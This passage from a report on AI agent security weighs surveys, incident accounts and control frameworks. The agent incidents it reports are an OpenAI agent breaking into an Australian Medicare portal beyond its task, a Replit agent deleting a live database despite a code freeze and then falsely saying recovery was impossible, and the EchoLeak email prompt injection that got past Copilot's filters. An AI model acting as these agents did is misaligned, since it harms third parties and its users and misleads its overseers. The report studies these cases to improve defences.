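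One explanation is slow approval. Several of the organisations still use review processes designed for six-month IT projects. If a team has to wait a month for permission to run a two-week experiment, it may go ahead without asking, leaving the security department with no record of the agent. A strict rule can therefore leave an organisation with less control than a lighter one that people follow. Likewise, the cyber security agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk work protects an organisation only if staff don't quietly use them for riskier work.

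The Brazilian bank Bradesco tries to speed up the review by sorting projects with a classification tree of three fixed questions: does the project use personal data, does it run live or in batches, and must a person stay involved? Bradesco has decided in advance which risk level and controls follow from each combination of answers, which avoids one weakness of IMDA's ten unweighted factors. But the questions don't cover whether the agent will read text from strangers.

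AWS recommends starting with human approval, giving an agent more autonomy only after it has proved reliable, and enforcing security limits outside the agent. This agrees with the government guidance, but it is also in AWS's commercial interest. According to the research firm Forrester, AWS's agent platform includes such limits through a feature called AgentCore Policy.

The report's figures come from a separate survey of European businesses that AWS commissioned from Strand Partners. More than half used AI, but only 24% had a documented approach to using it responsibly and 10% had a data governance strategy. A written policy is easy to count but may have little effect. A firm could have one and never have checked an agent's permissions, or have excellent access controls without one.

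### Evidence that doesn't rely on surveys

Anthropic's usage logs on how people supervise Claude Code are better evidence of behaviour than any of the surveys, because they do not rely on managers guessing what their agents do. However, the data cover one company's product and mainly one kind of work, and Anthropic, as the developer, decides what to publish.

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer, Feng and colleagues used public information and correspondence with developers to document 30 prominent agents. They found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations, so a deployer may be unable to compare two agents' resistance to attack. The index covers what developers disclose, so it can't show how carefully customers set the agents up.

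### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia when it broke into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got in and retrieved public and non-public data.

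The agent could reach the open internet, and a flaw in the portal gave it access to the server. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had sent commands through the portal's public interface, without an account or password, and that the server had run them. The model read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Australian government hasn't found any either, and that the portal was separate from the systems that hold those records.

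None of these accounts mentions an attacker. The agent had an ordinary research task and went well beyond it, so a filter for malicious instructions would not have helped. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A list of approved websites, which IMDA suggests for computer-use agents, might have made little difference, because an official statistics site is an obvious place to look up medical spending and could well have been on the list. OpenAI would also have had to restrict what the agent could send to the site.

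Monitoring missed the breach for much longer than the break-in took. By Stone's count, OpenAI discovered it 54 days later. Information Age reports that OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A way to stop agents quickly, such as OpenAI's Control Room, would not have helped while the breach went unnoticed, because nobody would have known to use it.

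OpenAI then waited about another month before emailing a warning to Services Australia, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. A deployer needs to know in advance whom to contact at another organisation if its agent damages that organisation's systems, and few of the frameworks' controls cover this.

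Some facts are still disputed or missing. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, say the portal contained private information, which fits poorly with Stone's account of a separate statistics system. The public accounts don't explain why the agent treated one agency's refusal as a reason to break into another's website. The case is weak evidence about office agents, since OpenAI was training and evaluating its own models, but it shows that an organisation can suffer harm from an agent it never deployed. Services Australia's only useful defences were to fix the flaw and monitor its own server.

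### The Binance theft

Thieves took about $6.3 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. According to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), Binance's report describes a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and the use of an internal AI tool. *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) explains that an engineer downloaded a malicious technical test during the fake recruitment process. The attackers then moved between developers' devices until they reached a service that authorises transfers from the exchange's wallets.

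Commentators describe AI's part in the theft differently. Landymore (2026), in *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames staff who had AI write code for them. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert said Binance's own AI tools had become part of the attack. Makhana Mornings notes that Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft.

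In the reported sequence, the most serious failure was that attackers could get from an engineer's computer to a service controlling billions of dollars. Separating the two was good practice before AI agents existed. An internal AI tool with trusted connections to several systems can make poor separation worse, because an attacker who takes over the tool may be able to use all of those connections. Hardy's compiler had a much simpler form of the same weakness.

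Cabral (2026) reports in *Fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that Binance rebuilt its systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials after the theft. Credentials that expired after each task might have given the attackers less time, but an attacker who controls an engineer's computer can wait for new ones. By 3 November, Binance counted about $2.85 billion as frozen or intercepted, which left roughly $3.5 billion beyond its reach.

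Binance's account of the theft is preliminary, and Binance, as the victim, has an interest in how the story is told. It would be unwise to use the theft as evidence for any one control on agents until an independent review is complete.

### The deleted database at Replit

A much smaller incident gives clearer evidence about controls. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it with a rollback.

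The freeze existed only in the agent's instructions, and the agent still had permission to delete live data. Deleting live data was far too dangerous to be controlled by a prompt alone. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the same mistake could have destroyed only test data.

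Recovery worked because the platform kept earlier versions. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent. Nobody has published a full technical investigation, so the reason for the deletion is uncertain. The agent's explanation that it had panicked was just more generated text and doesn't reveal what caused its actions.

### A flaw in Microsoft's office assistant

The best-documented case of prompt injection in an office assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Researchers found it before any known criminal did. Copilot answers questions using a person's emails, chats and files. An attacker could send an email containing instructions for Copilot, and the user did not have to click on anything for the attack to work. When the user later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve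 the email together with confidential material, then put that material in a web address that the user's software opened automatically.

Copilot had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Microsoft had installed protections, including a filter for injected instructions and limits on external links, but the researchers got around them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers. A customer could have reduced the exposure by keeping outside email away from Copilot, but this would have made it considerably less useful.

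EchoLeak showed that the attack was possible but caused no known loss. Other incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), compared with $4.99 million for data breaches generally. IBM counts only organisations that had a breach, so its average leaves out injections that did not lead to one.

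### Incidents without a denominator

Incidents show that a particular failure can happen, and they can suggest which control would have helped. But they can't show how risky agents are, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble. Twenty serious incidents in a year would be alarming if there were 1,000 agents, but very few if there were ten million.

OpenAI's review is rare in having a rough total to compare incidents against, but a low rate can mislead. A few break-ins among billions of runs would mean a tiny chance per run, which was irrelevant to Services Australia. The review also counted only what its methods detected, and it covered training and evaluation, not customers' use.

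The incidents that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Losses of billions are hard to hide, angry customers can post screenshots, and researchers earn credit for reporting flaws. A company whose agent sent a few salary records to the wrong client has strong reasons not to disclose it, and may not know it happened. Successful controls almost never make the news. When a payment system refuses a fraudulent transfer, the attempt is probably recorded only in a log.

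Ranking controls by how often they feature in incident reports is risky. The Instagram support breach, Replit's deletion and the Medicare break-in all point to the need for limits outside the model, which supports the frameworks' preference for system-level controls. But once investigators know what happened, they can usually name a hard limit that would have stopped it, and they rarely ask how much legitimate work the same limit would have blocked in the previous year.

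### What company case studies can prove

The case studies in Singapore's framework have a different bias. Companies and public bodies volunteered the 14 cases that IMDA includes alongside its own advice on OpenClaw. IMDA asks for more "case studies demonstrating how the framework can be applied for responsible agentic deployment". A case in which an organisation followed the framework and still lost customer data would not fit that request well, and the organisation's lawyers would probably object to submitting it.

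A self-reported case can prove that an arrangement is possible and supply details that official guidance leaves out, even if it was hand-picked rather than chosen at random. GovTech introduced coding agents without outside connections, so other agencies can't dismiss the idea as impractical. Tencent's case provides details of how it treats different commands.

A company's case study can't prove that its arrangement reduces harm. Suppose 100 companies introduce three risk tiers, and 20 of them have a serious incident in the first year. If 10 of the other 80 publish case studies and no one else does, readers will see only successes, even though a fifth of the companies had a serious incident. The tiers might not explain the successes either, since careful companies also tend to train staff and keep backups.

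Admissions of failure deserve more weight because contributors had a reason to leave them out. City Developments let Knovel describe how restricted users got around its agent's limits. Google and its government partners reported that their agents sometimes followed planted instructions, and Cyber Sierra disclosed that early versions relied on expired documents. In all three cases, testing revealed a fault. Most of the other cases describe a design and its intended benefits.

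A regulator could reduce the bias by having companies register each agent before launch, as medical researchers register clinical trials. Companies would state which errors they planned to count and report the results after a year, even if they were embarrassing. Few companies would agree to publish this under their own names, but IMDA could release the combined figures without identifying anyone.

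Experiments avoid the selection problem but usually test one control at a time. Noyan's permission experiment had no agent and no attacker, and Anthropic used planted commands to test approval by people who had nothing at stake. In a real company, controls affect each other. Narrower permissions might leave fewer requests to approve, so that reviewers read each one more carefully, but could also make reviewers complacent. Combining the results of separate experiments can't show which effect is larger.

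### Do organisations with a control have fewer incidents?

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) provides the most direct kind of evidence on least privilege, a comparison of similar organisations with and without it. Interviewers telephoned 205 infrastructure security leaders in December 2025, all in the US according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. Among organisations with "over-privileged" AI systems, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those with least-privileged access.

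Teleport, which sells access control, calls the link between least privilege and fewer incidents its most important finding. In *2026 Research*, an article for the company, Pitts (2026) writes that applying least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x", but the survey can't show that least privilege caused the difference.

Teleport doesn't give the size of the two groups, but its other results allow an estimate. It reports that 70% of organisations give AI more access than a person would get for the same task. If these are the over-privileged group, the overall incident rate should be

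0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% = 58%

This almost matches the 59% in the survey who had either a confirmed incident (35%) or a suspected one (24%), so the 76% and 17% probably include suspected incidents. The least-privilege group would have had about 60 organisations, of which about ten reported an incident. The gap between the groups is too large to be due to chance alone, but it could have several other causes.

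- **Heavier use.** Organisations that rely more on AI may give it more access and also have more chances for something to go wrong. Financial services firms had an incident rate of 84%, compared with 44% in government and education, and Teleport itself suggests that finance is further ahead in adoption.
- **Hindsight.** The same person rated the access and reported the incidents. Someone who has just dealt with an incident is more likely to conclude that the AI had too much access.
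- **Definitions.** The interviewers asked about access compared with a human's, while Teleport describes the result as access beyond what the AI needed. An AI system that scans every server for faults may need more access than any single engineer.

The survey's correlations do not establish causes. Organisations that felt confident about their AI had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Pitts suggests that this is because confident organisations have deployed more complex agents. The same explanation might account for part of the gap in the least-privilege comparison.

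IBM's study of 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach allows a second comparison, though IBM doesn't make it. About one in five had a breach involving an attack on their AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Across the whole sample, 40% used such controls. If both percentages use the same definition, the figures are roughly as follows.

| | Organisations | With an AI-related breach | Share |
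|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls on AI | 241 | 10 | 4% |
| No access controls on AI | 361 | 111 | 31% |

The ratio is more than seven to one, compared with about 4.5 to one in Teleport's survey, but IBM's comparison has similar problems. An investigator who finds that an attacker got into an AI system will rarely describe its access controls as proper. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, so the figures can't show whether access controls prevent breaches overall. IBM also sells data security tools. Still, two surveys with different samples and methods found a difference in the same direction, which is what we would expect from least privilege because an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have.

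The evidence for other controls is weaker. In March 2026, the consultancy BCG surveyed 302 chief information security officers with the research company GLG. Those with seven or more AI security controls reported a meaningful effect on threats, but this was their own judgement, and people who have spent heavily on controls are unlikely to say they don't work. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval uses logs, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

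A company with many agents could run a fairer test during a staged rollout. It could randomly choose which teams get task-scoped permissions first, leave the others on their existing permissions for six months, and count unauthorised actions in both groups. Random selection would tend to even out differences in use and caution between the groups. If the true incident rates were 2% and 1%, the company would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, more than most companies have. But if least privilege really cut the rate from 76% to 17%, about 15 organisations in each group would probably be enough.
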